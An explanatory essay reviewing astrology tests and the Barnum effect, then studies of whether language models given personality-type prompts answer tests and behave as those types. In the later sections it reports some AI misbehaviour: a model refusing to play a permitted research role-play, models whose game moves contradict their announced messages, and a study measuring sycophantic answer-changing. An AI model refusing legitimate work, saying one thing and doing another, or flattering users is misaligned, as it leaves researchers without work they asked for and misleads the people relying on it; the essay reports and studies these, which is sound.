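Ertel has other complaints about the design. The two wrong profiles were random, so the three could be hard to tell apart. Teresa Hamilton, an astrologer whom Carlson thanked for valuable suggestions, later said that he had followed none of them. Carlson also hid the sex of each chart's owner, although the CPI has different norms for men and women. (He did this so that astrologers couldn't rule out a profile by its sex.)

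Ertel is right that Carlson concluded too much. The experiment refutes the prediction of 50%, but 116 charts are too few to rule out a small effect. The positive evidence is weak. The extra hits come almost entirely from second choices, and if astrologers could read character from a chart, you would expect their first choices to benefit most. Of the 19 profiles they rated 9 or 10, only five were right, which is worse than guessing. Ertel treats the ratings as a replication of the rankings, but the same astrologers judged the same profiles for both, so a lucky streak in one would probably show up in the other. He says the results don't verify astrology, and suggests that any successful astrologers might be psychic.

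Robert Currey, who sells astrological services, makes a stronger claim in *U-turn in Carlson's Astrology Test?* (2011). He argues from Ertel's reanalysis that the astrologers did better than chance can explain. Critics reply that one borderline result isn't enough. *A Muddled Defense of Astrology* (2015), a response to Currey's wider case, asks for evidence that is statistically significant, rigorous, reasonably large and reliably replicated, all at once.

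The replication record is poor. Geoffrey Dean, a former professional astrologer who quit after his own controlled tests failed, has collected 54 studies in which astrologers matched charts to people. *Meta-analyses of nearly 300 empirical studies* reports that they involved 742 astrologers and 1,407 charts, and that the average result was equivalent to 51.75% correct, where guessing gives 50%, or a correlation of about 0.035. *Dr Geoffrey Dean & Research Sceptical of Astrology*, on Currey's website, objects that this average mixes studies too different to combine, including a large test of Indian astrologers. This may be a fair criticism, but it doesn't help astrology much, because Ertel's own estimates of the effect in Carlson's data are only 0.10 and 0.15, whereas the astrologers Dean surveyed thought that charts fit people to a degree equivalent to a correlation of about 0.7.

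*Can astrologers truly gain insights about people from entire astrological charts?* (Greenberg and Ferretti, 2024) describes a new test that Clearer Thinking ran in response to the complaints about its first one. Six astrologers helped design it. For each of 12 questions, participants read 50 pieces of information about a real person, including a short life story and a description of their own personality, and tried to pick that person's chart from five. The other four charts used random dates, times and places. The first astrologer to get at least 11 right would win $1,000. The main analysis covered 152 people who had some experience of astrology and expected to beat chance.

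Someone guessing would get 2.4 questions right on average. The astrologers got 2.49, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.29 to 2.70, and none of them got more than five.

| Self-rated experience | Astrologers | Questions they thought they got right | Questions they got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 52 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| Experienced amateur | 47 | 6.3 | 2.7 |
| Between amateur and expert | 38 | 6.7 | 2.4 |
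| Expert, but not world-class | 10 | 9.3 | 2.6 |
| World-class expert | 5 | 10.2 | 2.2 |

Only 15 of the astrologers called themselves experts, so one could object that most of the participants were amateurs. But even the most experienced group barely agreed with each other. Two of them picked the same chart 28% of the time, compared with 20% for two people choosing at random. If experts read the same chart in different ways, most of them must be wrong, even if astrology works. The 29 practitioners of Hellenistic astrology did beat chance, with an average of 2.9 right (p = 0.036), but Greenberg and Ferretti tested 20 traditions, so you would expect about one such result by luck.

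### Why do the descriptions feel true?

In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer published an experiment on his own students. He gave 39 of them a personality test, and a week later handed each one a sketch supposedly based on their answers. They rated how well it described them on a scale from 0 to 5, and the average was about 4.3. They then found out that they had all received the same sketch, which Forer had taken mostly from a newsstand astrology book. Among other things, the sketch described them as critical of themselves, as having a lot of unused potential, and as sometimes outgoing and sometimes reserved.

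This is the Barnum effect, named after the showman P. T. Barnum. The students weren't exactly wrong, because most people are self-critical and outgoing only on some days. But a sentence that is true of nearly everyone doesn't distinguish one person from another. A reader who thinks of an example from their own life supplies the missing detail, and may give the astrologer credit for it.

A fairer test is to ask people to pick their own reading out of several, as Carlson did. Dean found 11 studies in which the readings contained no clues such as the name or a description of the person's Sun sign. People did about as well as they would have by guessing, with an average correlation of 0.02. In seven studies where the readings contained such clues, the correlation was 0.20. Many people evidently recognise what their sign is meant to be like.

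This knowledge can also affect how people describe themselves. Astrologers traditionally consider every other sign, starting with Aries, to be extraverted and the rest, such as Taurus, to be introverted. In the 1970s researchers found that people's scores on extraversion questionnaires followed this pattern slightly, and astrologers hailed it as scientific proof. Across 27 studies, Dean puts the correlation at 0.07, or about half a percent of the variance. But the correlation was about zero (−0.02) in nine further comparisons, which either used people who didn't know their Sun sign or looked at the Moon sign, which few people know.

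The likely explanation is self-attribution, in which people adopt the traits they have read about. Sagittarians are supposedly sociable, so a Sagittarian who can't decide whether to tick "I like going to parties" may lean towards yes. The effect is tiny, and because it comes from questionnaires, it doesn't show that Sagittarians go to more parties. It can still mislead researchers, because a study of people who know their signs may seem to confirm astrology even if the planets have no effect. *Understanding Astrology* (Astrology and Science, 2022), which Dean co-wrote, reviews about a thousand studies and attributes the few results that seem to favour astrology to this kind of prior knowledge.

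People can also find a prediction convincing when it has no basis. For *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024), a master's thesis at MIT, 238 participants filled in astrology and personality questionnaires and played a simulated investment game. They then read fictitious predictions about how they would invest in future, supposedly based on astrology, personality psychology or an AI's analysis of their play. Half of the participants got favourable predictions and half got unfavourable ones, and everyone rated how valid, reliable, useful and personal the predictions seemed.

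People who believed the astrological and personality-based predictions also tended to believe the AI's. Paranormal beliefs, a positive attitude to AI and conscientiousness were all significantly linked to how believable people found the predictions. Lee had expected people who think more reflectively to trust the AI over the other two sources, but thinking style made no significant difference. Lee concludes that belief depends more on intuition and mental shortcuts than on critical evaluation. That is plausible, but it doesn't fit well with the result for thinking style, since people who rely less on intuition should have been harder to convince.

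Participants who got favourable predictions rated them as significantly more valid, personal, reliable and useful than those who got unfavourable ones did, although the researchers had made up both.

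## Does a model told its type answer a personality test as that type?

When a prompt assigns a Myers-Briggs type, some models answer a personality test much as that type would, and others get the same result whatever the type. Matching the type is less impressive than it sounds, because many of the questions are about something the model has just read in its prompt.

### What type is a model before anyone gives it one?

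You can judge the effect of a type prompt only if you know how the model scores without it. A model that already scores as an ENFJ will score as one when told it is an ENFJ, even if the prompt has no effect.

La Cava and Tagarelli (2025), in *Open Models, Closed Minds?*, tested 12 open models from early 2024, which anyone can download. They used the 60 statements of the 16Personalities test because the official MBTI costs about $60 per test and they needed around 20,000 results. Each model saw one statement at a time, in random order, and chose one of seven answers from "Agree" to "Disagree". The most common type was ENFJ, which is supposedly rare in people. Mixtral tested as INFJ, Mistral as ESFJ and Vicuna as ENTJ, and all 12 models were J types.

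These results were for a temperature close to zero. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are. At 0.7, the Llama models, Gemma and Phi-3 still tested as ENFJ, but Falcon's results were spread across 12 types.

In *When Personality Meets Quantization*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined whether quantization changes a model's test result. Quantization saves memory by rounding a model's parameters, usually stored as 16-bit numbers, to fewer bits. Fu and colleagues tested six open models from 2024 and early 2025 at full precision, in two 4-bit versions and in a 2-bit version, always taking the most probable answer to remove chance. Of the 24 results, 19 were ENFJ and five were ENTJ. Five of the 18 compressed copies got a different type from the original, with only the T/F letter changed.

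Why are so many models ENFJs? Fu and colleagues suspect that it comes from training them to be warm, supportive assistants. That is plausible, but the questionnaire may also be partly responsible. In their scoring, each answer is worth between +3 for "Agree" and −3 for "Disagree", and the score for a scale is

*S* = Σ *yᵢsᵢ*

where *sᵢ* is the value of answer *i*, and *yᵢ* is +1 if agreeing with the statement favours one letter and −1 if it favours the other. Agreeing with "You like to have a to-do list for each day" adds 3 points towards J, and agreeing with "You struggle with deadlines" takes 3 away.

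The list of statements that Fu and colleagues print isn't balanced. If each scale had as many statements for one letter as for the other, a model that agreed with everything would score zero.

| Scale | Statements for one letter | Statements for the other | Result of agreeing with all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| E/I | 7 for E | 5 for I | E |
| S/N | 7 for N | 5 for S | N |
| T/F | 8 for F | 5 for T | F |
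| J/P | 7 for J | 5 for P | J |

(The remaining 11 statements belong to the assertive/turbulent scale.) So a model that answered "Agree" to every statement would score as an ENFJ. Psychologists use the term "acquiescence" for a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Even a mild tendency to agree could change the result on a scale where the score was close.

An older study fits this explanation. Pan and Zeng (2023), in *Do LLMs Possess a Personality?*, used a different test, with 93 questions that each offer two alternatives, so there is no statement to agree with. None of their six models came out as an ENFJ. ChatGPT was an ENTJ, GPT-4 an INTJ, Bloom an ISTJ, OpenLlama an INFJ, and the two Baichuan models an ENFP and an INFP. The models were also different, so the comparison is only suggestive. It would be better to test the same models with reworded statements or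 with the list of answers reversed. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) uses Big Five prompts with answers starting from "Agree strongly" and others starting from "Disagree strongly", which would give opposite results for a model that simply favours the first option.

Four-letter types also exaggerate small changes in a model's answers, as they do for people. Bloom scored 14 to 12 for S, 13 to 11 for T and 12 to 10 for J, so a single changed answer could produce a tie on any of these scales. After Pan and Zeng trained Bloom further on Chinese Wikipedia, its type changed from ISTJ to INTP, although the totals had moved by just one answer on each of three scales. S/N and J/P were now tied, and the scoring gave ties to N and P.

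A newer study tested how stable default scores are, though not for Myers-Briggs types. Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, gave 11 psychological questionnaires in Russian to 22 recent models, including DeepSeek-V4. They ran each questionnaire three times at each of several temperatures. Scores on the Big Five and on another general personality questionnaire hardly changed, while scores for anxiety and depression varied more. However, the researchers changed only the temperature, so a model with stable scores could still answer a reworded question differently.

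Almost all of their models scored high on neuroticism, the only Big Five trait that was generally low in La Cava and Tagarelli's results. The two studies used different models, languages and questionnaires, so it's impossible to say which difference explains the contrast.

### Can a prompt change the result?

Pan and Zeng's first attempts mostly failed. They told Bloom that it was outgoing, imaginative and spontaneous, but its E/I score didn't change, so it remained an introvert. They describe the effect as a change to one question, which is true of the S/N scale, but their table also shows two answers moving from J to P. They told Baichuan, an ENFP by default, that it was highly introverted, practical and fond of planning. It remained an ENFP, and its S/N score moved by one answer in the wrong direction. Three example answers in the style of the desired type had just as little effect.

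ChatGPT did change type when given a role description, going from ENTJ to INFP, and its extraversion score fell from 12 to 1. Pan and Zeng attribute the difference to instruction tuning, extra training that teaches a model to do what a prompt asks. A model without it mainly continues text, and a description at the top may have little influence on which of two letters it picks.

Nearly all of La Cava and Tagarelli's models from early 2024 had received such training, but many still failed. The prompt named a type and described its general traits, strengths, weaknesses, suitable careers, relationships and behaviour under stress. Each model took the test 30 times for each of the sixteen types. The table gives the percentage of tests in which all four letters matched the prompt.

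| Model | Temperature 0.01 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| SOLAR 10.7B | 78.5% | 74.4% |
| Dolphin 7B | 65.4% | 63.3% |
| NeuralChat 7B | 57.7% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.7% | 47.9% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 29.8% | 27.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 28.3% | 26.5% |
| Falcon 7B | 19.0% | 7.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 18.8% | 19.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 6.2% | 12.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.2% | 9.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| Mixtral 46.7B | 6.2% | 6.0% |

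A success rate of 6.2% is one in 16, which is what a model scores if it gives the same type every time. At the low temperature, Mistral was an ESFJ for all 16 prompts and Vicuna was always an ENFJ. Mixtral alternated between INFJ and ENFJ, whatever the prompt. La Cava and Tagarelli call such models "closed-minded". SOLAR, the best model, matched 12 of the 16 types perfectly at the low temperature. On most of the others, it settled on a single wrong type.

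The extended version of the study, *Open Models, Closed Minds?* (La Cava, Costa and Tagarelli, 2024), suggests that the failing models knew what the types were. The researchers asked each model to describe the sixteen types and scored how close its descriptions were in meaning to those of experts, with 1 as a perfect match. Mistral scored 0.660 and Dolphin 0.662, yet Dolphin passed ten times as often. Gemma had the highest score, 0.732, and passed less than a fifth of the time.

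Dolphin and NeuralChat are both versions of Mistral with different training after the initial learning from text. This suggests that the later training decides whether a model follows a type prompt. Mixtral was the largest model in the study and came last, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

Mistral's and Mixtral's scores also hardly changed when La Cava and Tagarelli asked them to score high on one of the Big Five traits, so their failure isn't specific to Myers-Briggs types. Adding a suitable profession to the prompt helped mainly the models that already followed it well. With a profession, nine of the 12 models matched the ENFJ type almost perfectly, but most of them already tested as ENFJs by default.

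A model can also get all four letters right while matching some of them only weakly. *Structured Personality Control and Adaptation for LLM Agents* (2026) reports how many of a GPT model's answers fitted each letter of its assigned type on a 93-question test. As an INTJ, the model gave fitting answers to nearly all the questions. As an ISFP, it chose the sensing answer only 54% of the time, and as an INTP it chose the perceiving answer 59% of the time. Both scores would still be enough for the right letter. A more elaborate way of setting the personality raised these figures to about 91%, but it also lowered the share of thinking answers the model gave as an ISTP from 99% to 79%.

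### What happens when the model is compressed?

Fu and colleagues repeated the test at each level of precision with type prompts, which again contained both the type's name and a long description. The table shows how many of the sixteen types each model matched.

| Model | Full precision | 4-bit (GPTQ) | 4-bit (AWQ) | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 6 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
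| Qwen2.5 14B | 13 | 12 | 10 | 1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 13 | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1 | 9 | 10 | 2 |

Compressing the four smaller models to 4 bits made little difference. Each 4-bit copy got the same type as its original for at least 12 of the 16 prompts. Compressing them to 2 bits mostly destroyed their ability to follow the prompt, and two of the 2-bit copies tested as ENFJ every time.

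Oddly, the two largest models were ENFJs for all sixteen prompts at full precision, while their 4-bit copies followed most of the prompts. Fu and colleagues say that large models are robust to prompting and that quantization weakens this robustness. But it would be strange if rounding a model's parameters made it much better at following instructions. The full-precision models may instead have been recorded as answering "Agree" to every statement, which would make them ENFJs every time. "Agree" is option A, the first in the prompt, so the cause could be the way the models handled the answer format or a fault in the software that read their answers. Only the answers to individual statements would show whether this happened, so the result isn't good evidence that large models resist type prompts.

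The version of a model matters as well. La Cava and Tagarelli's Mistral 7B was version 0.1, an ESFJ that ignored every prompt, whereas Fu and colleagues' version 0.3 was an ENFJ by default and matched six types. (The two studies also collected the answers differently.)

Some types were much harder to produce than others. Across all six models and four levels of precision, none of the 24 attempts at an ISTP succeeded, and only two attempts at an INTP did. All 24 ISTP attempts came out as J rather than P, usually as an ISTJ or INTJ. Fu and colleagues conclude that the traits of ENFJ, which is the opposite of ISTP on every letter, are partly built into the models and hard to override.

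A mismatch between the prompt and the test may also contribute. The descriptions in La Cava and colleagues' prompts came from the Myers & Briggs Foundation's website, and Fu and colleagues used descriptions with the same seven headings. The test statements came from 16Personalities, which defines some of the letters differently. In the ISTP prompt, the character is flexible and adaptable, but also values efficiency and organises facts logically. A model given that prompt might reasonably respond to statements about chores and to-do lists as an organised person would.

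Fu and colleagues also looked at how the answer develops inside the model. A language model processes its input in a series of layers, and they estimated how probable each of the seven answers was at every layer. They measured the uncertainty as entropy,

*H* = −Σ *pₖ* log *pₖ*

where *pₖ* is the probability of answer *k*. Entropy is 0 if one answer is certain and about 1.95 if all seven are equally likely. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, it stayed high until roughly layer 21 and then fell sharply. An ENFJ prompt made the model more certain of its answers in the later layers, and an ISTP prompt made it less certain.

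They compare this to people who feel ambivalent before they form a settled view of themselves. The comparison is weak, because a model may compute its answer to any multiple-choice question only in the later layers. The effect of the ISTP prompt is more interesting, since it suggests that the prompt and the default persona favour different answers.

In a further experiment, they mixed the answer probabilities from an earlier layer back into the final ones:

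log *p*(final) + *λ* log *p*(earlier)

As *λ* increased, the full-precision Llama 3.1 8B tested as several different types if it had no type prompt, but kept testing as an ENFJ if the prompt told it to be one. The smallest *λ* used was 5, which gives the earlier layer five times the weight of the final one. This is a drastic intervention that wouldn't happen in normal use.

### How did MBTI-in-Thoughts check its characters?

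Besta and colleagues built a personality test into their framework, MBTI-in-Thoughts, and tried it on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The model took the 60-item 16Personalities test as each of the sixteen types and answered every item five times at a temperature of 1. The 16Personalities website then scored the answers.

The scores separated clearly on the E/I, T/F and J/P scales. Sensing and intuitive characters also differed, but less clearly for some types. Besta and colleagues show the spread of the scores on each scale but don't report how many of the sixteen characters got all four letters right.

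The prompt in their appendix gives the model a lot of help. For each item, it contains:

1. an instruction to answer as someone with the named type, including the type's strengths and weaknesses
2. the seven possible answers, with an instruction to write a short justification before choosing one
3. four worked examples, one for each dichotomy
4. the statement to rate

The worked examples match the target type, apart from the mix-up between INFJ and INTJ in the printed sample. In one, the statement is about enjoying impromptu get-togethers with a large group of friends. The sample answer begins "As an introverted personality", explains that such events are overwhelming, and ends with "Generally Disagree". The model then has to rate a statement about finding it daunting to network with strangers. It only has to recognise another question about introversion and continue the pattern. Because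 it writes the justification first, it will probably start by naming its assigned trait, and the rating then follows from what it has just written.

This may also help to explain the weaker result for S/N. Besta and colleagues suggest that the difference between sensing and intuition is too abstract to come across in a short answer. But their S/N example concerns established methods based on evidence, while the statements that Fu and colleagues print for this scale are about things like art museums, life after death and the endings of films. A model would find it harder to copy the example there. (The networking statement isn't on that list, so Besta and colleagues apparently used a different version of the test.)

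In a second version, the prompt described the type without naming it. The scores were less distinct but still separated the two sides of each scale. Besta and colleagues don't say whether they kept the four examples in this version. If they did, phrases such as "As an introverted personality" would have given the model its letters anyway.

Having the model answer each item five times shows how much its scores vary by chance, but not whether it would still pass without the examples or with reworded statements.

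### What does a pass prove?

Suppose a model's prompt includes the sentence "You plan each day in advance and like to work from a list." The test then presents the statement "You like to have a to-do list for each day." The model answers "Agree" and gets three points towards J.

Given the same description of a woman called Nora and asked whether she would agree with the statement, the model would give the same answer without adopting any personality. Checking a persona with a questionnaire is therefore circular, because the prompt supplies the answers that the test counts as evidence.

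This example is invented, but real prompts are just as close in wording to the test items. The quotations below are from the prompts and test items that Fu and colleagues used.

| Type | In the prompt | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| ESFP | "May struggle with deadlines" | "You struggle with deadlines." |
| ESTP | "Bored by theory and conceptual explanations" | "You become bored or lose interest when the discussion gets highly theoretical." |
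| ISFP | "May postpone decisions" | "You usually postpone finalizing decisions for as long as possible." |

A person taking the test answers from experience. Somebody who agrees that they struggle with deadlines has presumably missed a few, and their friends could confirm it. The ESFP character has never had a deadline, so its answer is based only on a line in the prompt and whatever the model learned about ESFPs in training.

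A pass shows that the model can connect the prompt to the questions and give answers that differ from its defaults. Mistral 7B couldn't do this in 2024. Failures are more informative than passes, because if a model doesn't agree that it struggles with deadlines right after reading that it does, there is little reason to expect the prompt to have subtler effects.

Giving the model only the type label would make the test less circular. But La Cava and Tagarelli always added a description, as did Fu and colleagues, and the prompt that Besta and colleagues print for their check includes worked examples. Even with only a label, a pass would mainly show that the model knows the stereotype of, for example, an ESFP.

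One alternative is to infer the type from longer answers. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a model four open-ended tasks, one for each dichotomy, and a second model, the LLM judge, scores the answers and picks the letters. If the model responds to a travel request with a day-by-day schedule, it counts as judging, and if it offers a flexible list of options, it counts as perceiving. This at least tests the model's behavior rather than its description of itself. But each letter depends on a single answer, and the scoring guide treats chatty answers with analogies as extraverted and concise, technical ones as introverted, so a model could be scored as introverted just because someone asked it to be brief.

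## Does the model's behaviour follow the type it was given?

A type prompt can change what a model does as well as how it answers a questionnaire, but mainly when the prompt's wording suggests the behaviour. Models prompted as feeling types write more emotional stories and cooperate more in games than models prompted as thinking types. When the prompt and the task are less closely linked, the effect is often weak, and sometimes a model does the opposite of what people with the same trait do.

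### Do feeling types write more emotional stories?

After checking their characters with a questionnaire, Besta and colleagues had them write fiction. They picked 100 prompts at random from a collection based on the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts. For each prompt, Qwen3-235B, an open model from 2025, wrote a story of about 500 words as each of the sixteen types, as an expert with no particular personality, and with no persona. An LLM judge rated these stories, along with the most popular human story for each prompt, on qualities such as how emotional and personal they were and whether they ended happily.

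Feeling types scored higher than thinking types on all three of these qualities, most clearly INFP, INFJ and ISFP. Feeling types also scored higher than the expert and the version with no persona, so low scores from the thinking types don't fully explain the gap.

However, the prompt strongly pushed the model towards this result. Before writing the story, the model had to explain how the task related to its personality, starting with "I am a(n) [your personality type] and". It then had to reason about the story, with instructions that it was "absolutely necessary" to mention its personality traits while doing so. Qwen3 can evidently write to a stereotype on request, but the difference might be much smaller if a user just typed "you are an INFP" and later asked for a story.

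### How did the types play games?

Besta and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, play games in which each player's points depend on both players' choices. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In Hawk-Dove, they choose between an aggressive move (hawk) and a conciliatory one (dove).

| Game | Both cooperate or play dove | You cooperate or play dove, the other doesn't | You defect or play hawk, the other doesn't | Both defect or play hawk |
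|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 points each | 0 for you, 5 for them | 5 for you, 0 for them | 1 point each |
| Hawk-Dove | 2 points each | 1 for you, 3 for them | 3 for you, 1 for them | 0 points each |

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting always earns you more. If the other player cooperates, you get 5 points rather than 3, and if they defect, you get 1 rather than 0. But if both players reason this way, they get 1 point each when they could have had 3. In Hawk-Dove, neither move is always better, because playing hawk is better against a dove and playing dove is better against a hawk.

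The players met for several rounds and could see the earlier moves. In each round they exchanged one message and then chose a move, which didn't have to match what they had announced. They didn't know each other's type. The prompt told them to get the most points for themselves without worrying about fairness, and then to act according to the game so far and their personality.

| What the researchers measured | Result for one side | Result for the other |
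|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which the player defected (Prisoner's Dilemma) | Thinking: about 90% | Feeling: about 50% |
| How often the player switched moves | Thinking: 0.07 | Feeling: 0.16 |
| How often the player kept to its announced move | Introverts: 0.54 | Extraverts: 0.33 |

The thinking types defected most of the time and the feeling types only half the time, which is a large gap. The instruction to win points favours defecting, so the thinking types followed the prompt more often.

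Besta and colleagues conclude that thinking types suit competitive tasks, but how well they do depends on the opponent. Suppose that players defect at these rates and choose independently of each other. In a mixed pair, the thinking type would average

(0.9 × 0.5 × 5) + (0.1 × 0.5 × 3) + (0.9 × 0.5 × 1) = 2.85

points per round, and the feeling type only 0.85. But two thinking types would average 1.29 points each, while two feeling types would get 2.25.

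The researchers interpret the thinking types' low switching rate as a sign of stable planning. There is a duller explanation, which is that a player who defects nine times out of ten has few opportunities to switch. If a player chose at random in each round and defected with probability *p*, its move would differ from the previous one with probability

2*p*(1 − *p*)

This is 0.18 for a player who defects 90% of the time and 0.50 for one who defects half the time. The reported rates are 39% and 32% of these figures, so once you allow for how often they defect, the feeling types weren't any more changeable. (This assumes that the switching and defection rates come from the same games.)

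The honesty result is also easy to overinterpret. Even the introverts' moves contradicted their messages in nearly half the rounds. A player counts as honest whenever its move matches its message, even if it threatens to defect and then does. The extraverts may therefore have scored lower only because they promised to cooperate more often, while playing the same moves as the introverts. Checking this would require counting the messages and the moves separately.

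Still, the gap between introverts and extraverts appeared in every game the researchers tried, including Stag Hunt and a version of Chicken. Judging types were also somewhat more honest than perceiving types, but this difference was smaller and less consistent. Introverts wrote longer justifications and took longer to respond. Besta and colleagues attribute this to deeper reflection, but a model also takes longer to respond when it writes more.

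The researchers chose these tasks because they expected personality to matter in them, so the tasks aren't a representative sample of what models do. They mention that standard tests of factual recall and reasoning showed little variation between types, and they left out results they didn't consider informative.

### Is it the type or the word "feeling"?

The F in INFP stands for "feeling", an ordinary English word. A model that had never been trained on Myers-Briggs theory could still write emotional stories as a "feeling" character and calculate its points as a "thinking" one.

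The longer trait descriptions make the guess even easier. The ESFJ text by Besta and colleagues includes the phrase "often putting their needs before your own", which is close to an instruction to cooperate. The INTJ text describes a logical strategist who tends to overlook other people's emotions.

The descriptions may also explain honesty, though the link seems less obvious because the word "introvert" has nothing to do with keeping promises. The descriptions of INTJ, INTP and ISFJ all include an honest way of communicating, while those of ESTP and ESFP include a persuasive one. The pattern isn't perfect, since the ESTJ also values honesty. This explanation would apply only if the players received the descriptions and not just the type labels.

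A few controls would help show whether the model is responding to the personality type or just to the words used to describe it. The simplest is to replace the type with an ordinary adjective, such as "You are an emotional person" or "You are a logical person". If one player still defects in 90% of rounds and the other in 50%, Myers-Briggs theory isn't needed to explain the effect. Another is to pair a code with the wrong description, such as INFP with the description of an ESTJ. A third is to invent a typology in which the letter F stands for something unrelated, such as "formal". If the model still cooperates more as an F, it must be drawing on what it learned about the real types.

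Researchers can also test whether the 16 types have any effect beyond that of their four separate letters. They can split the 16 type averages into an overall average, four effects for single letters and 11 for combinations of letters. If the combinations have no effect, "INFP" works like a list of four adjectives. Besta and colleagues describe their game results one letter at a time, which fits this simpler account but doesn't prove it.

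The names of the moves may matter as well, since "cooperate" sounds like something a caring person would do. In one of the study's additional games, the moves are called A and B, but the points are the same as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, apart from what looks like a misprint in one cell. If feeling types cooperated just as much in that game, they would be responding to the points rather than the word.

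### Do Big Five prompts make a model more cooperative?

Research on the Big Five is a useful comparison because one of its traits, agreeableness, is the closest match for the T/F scale. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) used the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same points but without messages. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 played 100 games of ten rounds against each of five simple programs. One always cooperated, one always defected and one chose at random. "Tit for tat" cooperated first and then copied the model's previous move, and "grim trigger" cooperated until the model defected and then always defected.

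The researchers gave each model a Big Five questionnaire 20 times and averaged its scores. They then put these scores in the prompt as the model's personality, and all three models cooperated more than they had without them. A high agreeableness score apparently worked as an instruction to be agreeable, because a correct description of how a model already behaves shouldn't change its behaviour.

This made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o easier to exploit, because they cooperated more with the program that always defected and lost points as a result. Without the scores, GPT-5 often defected in the last round, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. With the scores, it cooperated almost all the time with the three programs that rewarded cooperation, but hardly changed its behaviour towards the one that always defected.

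Sakai and colleagues then set one trait at a time to its minimum of 1 or maximum of 5 and left the others at their measured values. With agreeableness at 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated with any program, even the one that always cooperated with them. The other four traits affected cooperation much less. In GPT-4o, for example, maximum extraversion raised cooperation and maximum conscientiousness slightly lowered it.

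The researchers argue that models can't simply be matching words in the prompt, because word-matching would produce the same behaviour towards every opponent, and the models adjust to each one. This fits GPT-5 with its ordinary scores. But with agreeableness at 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 behaved the same way towards everyone, so an extreme prompt seems to override their strategy.

These results agree well with those from the Myers-Briggs games. In both, GPT-4o defected more when its prompt described someone less concerned with other people. "Thinking" had a weaker effect than minimum agreeableness, which makes sense, because a logical person needn't be selfish. In people, the Thinking/Feeling scale and agreeableness overlap only a little, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma the model treats them as nearly interchangeable.

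### Do the models behave like people with the same trait?

A model can follow its prompt without behaving like real people who have the trait. *Assessing Social Alignment* (Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues, 2024) used two classic experiments to compare prompted models with people.

The first was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing. Seven models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, played the role of the second player. The researchers varied agreeableness and openness over nine levels by adding words such as "a bit" or "extremely" to a list of adjectives, and ran each combination of level and offer 50 times.

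In people, agreeableness and openness both go with accepting unfair offers. Models prompted to be more agreeable did accept more offers, but those prompted to be more open accepted fewer, and this was true of all seven models. The openness result held across five different wordings with GPT-4o mini. In every model except GPT-4, at least one increase in the prompt's strength moved behaviour in the wrong direction.

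The second experiment was a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience study from the 1960s. An experimenter orders a "teacher" to give a "learner" stronger and stronger electric shocks for wrong answers. At 315 volts, the learner pounds on the wall and stops responding. The model wrote the teacher's actions as a continuing story, and an LLM judge decided at each stage whether the teacher had quit. The table shows the average level at which the teacher stopped, over 50 runs for each personality.

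| Model | Least agreeable | No personality prompt | Most agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.9 | 29.4 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.4 | 33.4 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.1 | 24.6 | 15.4 |

The most agreeable teachers quit earliest in all three models. With GPT-4o, they all stopped before the learner went silent. In the human study that Zakazov and colleagues use for comparison, agreeable people and conscientious people gave stronger shocks. Conscientiousness made no significant difference to when the models quit.

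The models' behaviour fits the ordinary meaning of "agreeable". An agreeable person is kind, and a kind person wouldn't give a stranger electric shocks. In the stories, too, the agreeable teachers often apologised and worried about the learner. Real people who score high on agreeableness are also kind, but they tend to be polite and cooperative as well, which in Milgram's laboratory meant doing what the experimenter asked. The prompt gave the models the stereotype of a kind person, while the human results reflect a conflict between kindness and cooperation.

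The human trend for Milgram comes from a single study, so it may not be reliable. But a researcher who used these models to predict how agreeable people would behave would have got the opposite of that trend, even though all the models had passed a 300-item personality questionnaire in their assigned character.

This is also a reason to be cautious about the Myers-Briggs games. Besta and colleagues compare their results mainly with the theory's descriptions of each type, which a model trained on such descriptions should match. A better test would compare the models with people of known types playing the same games.

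The effect also depends on the version of the model. Zakazov and colleagues tested two 2024 releases of GPT-4o and found that the newer one was less willing to give shocks and reacted much more strongly to the "most agreeable" prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't produce usable results because it kept refusing to pretend.

### Can a questionnaire predict what a model will do?

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested this more broadly. They gave 12 chat models, ranging from Qwen2.5 1.5B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, which is the ability to control yourself and stick to your goals. The same models then did tasks that measured:

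- risk-taking, by how many of 32 cards they turned over when good cards earned points and bad ones lost them
- social bias, by whether they linked pleasant or unpleasant words to different groups of people
- honesty, by whether their confidence matched their accuracy and stayed the same when they reviewed an answer
- sycophancy, by whether they changed their answer to a moral dilemma after hearing that the user disagreed

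Only about 24% of the links between a questionnaire score and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% pointed in the direction that research on people would predict, about what chance would produce. Qwen3-235B was the only model that did better than chance could easily explain, with 82% of its links pointing in the expected direction. GPT-4o reached 68%, which could have been luck.

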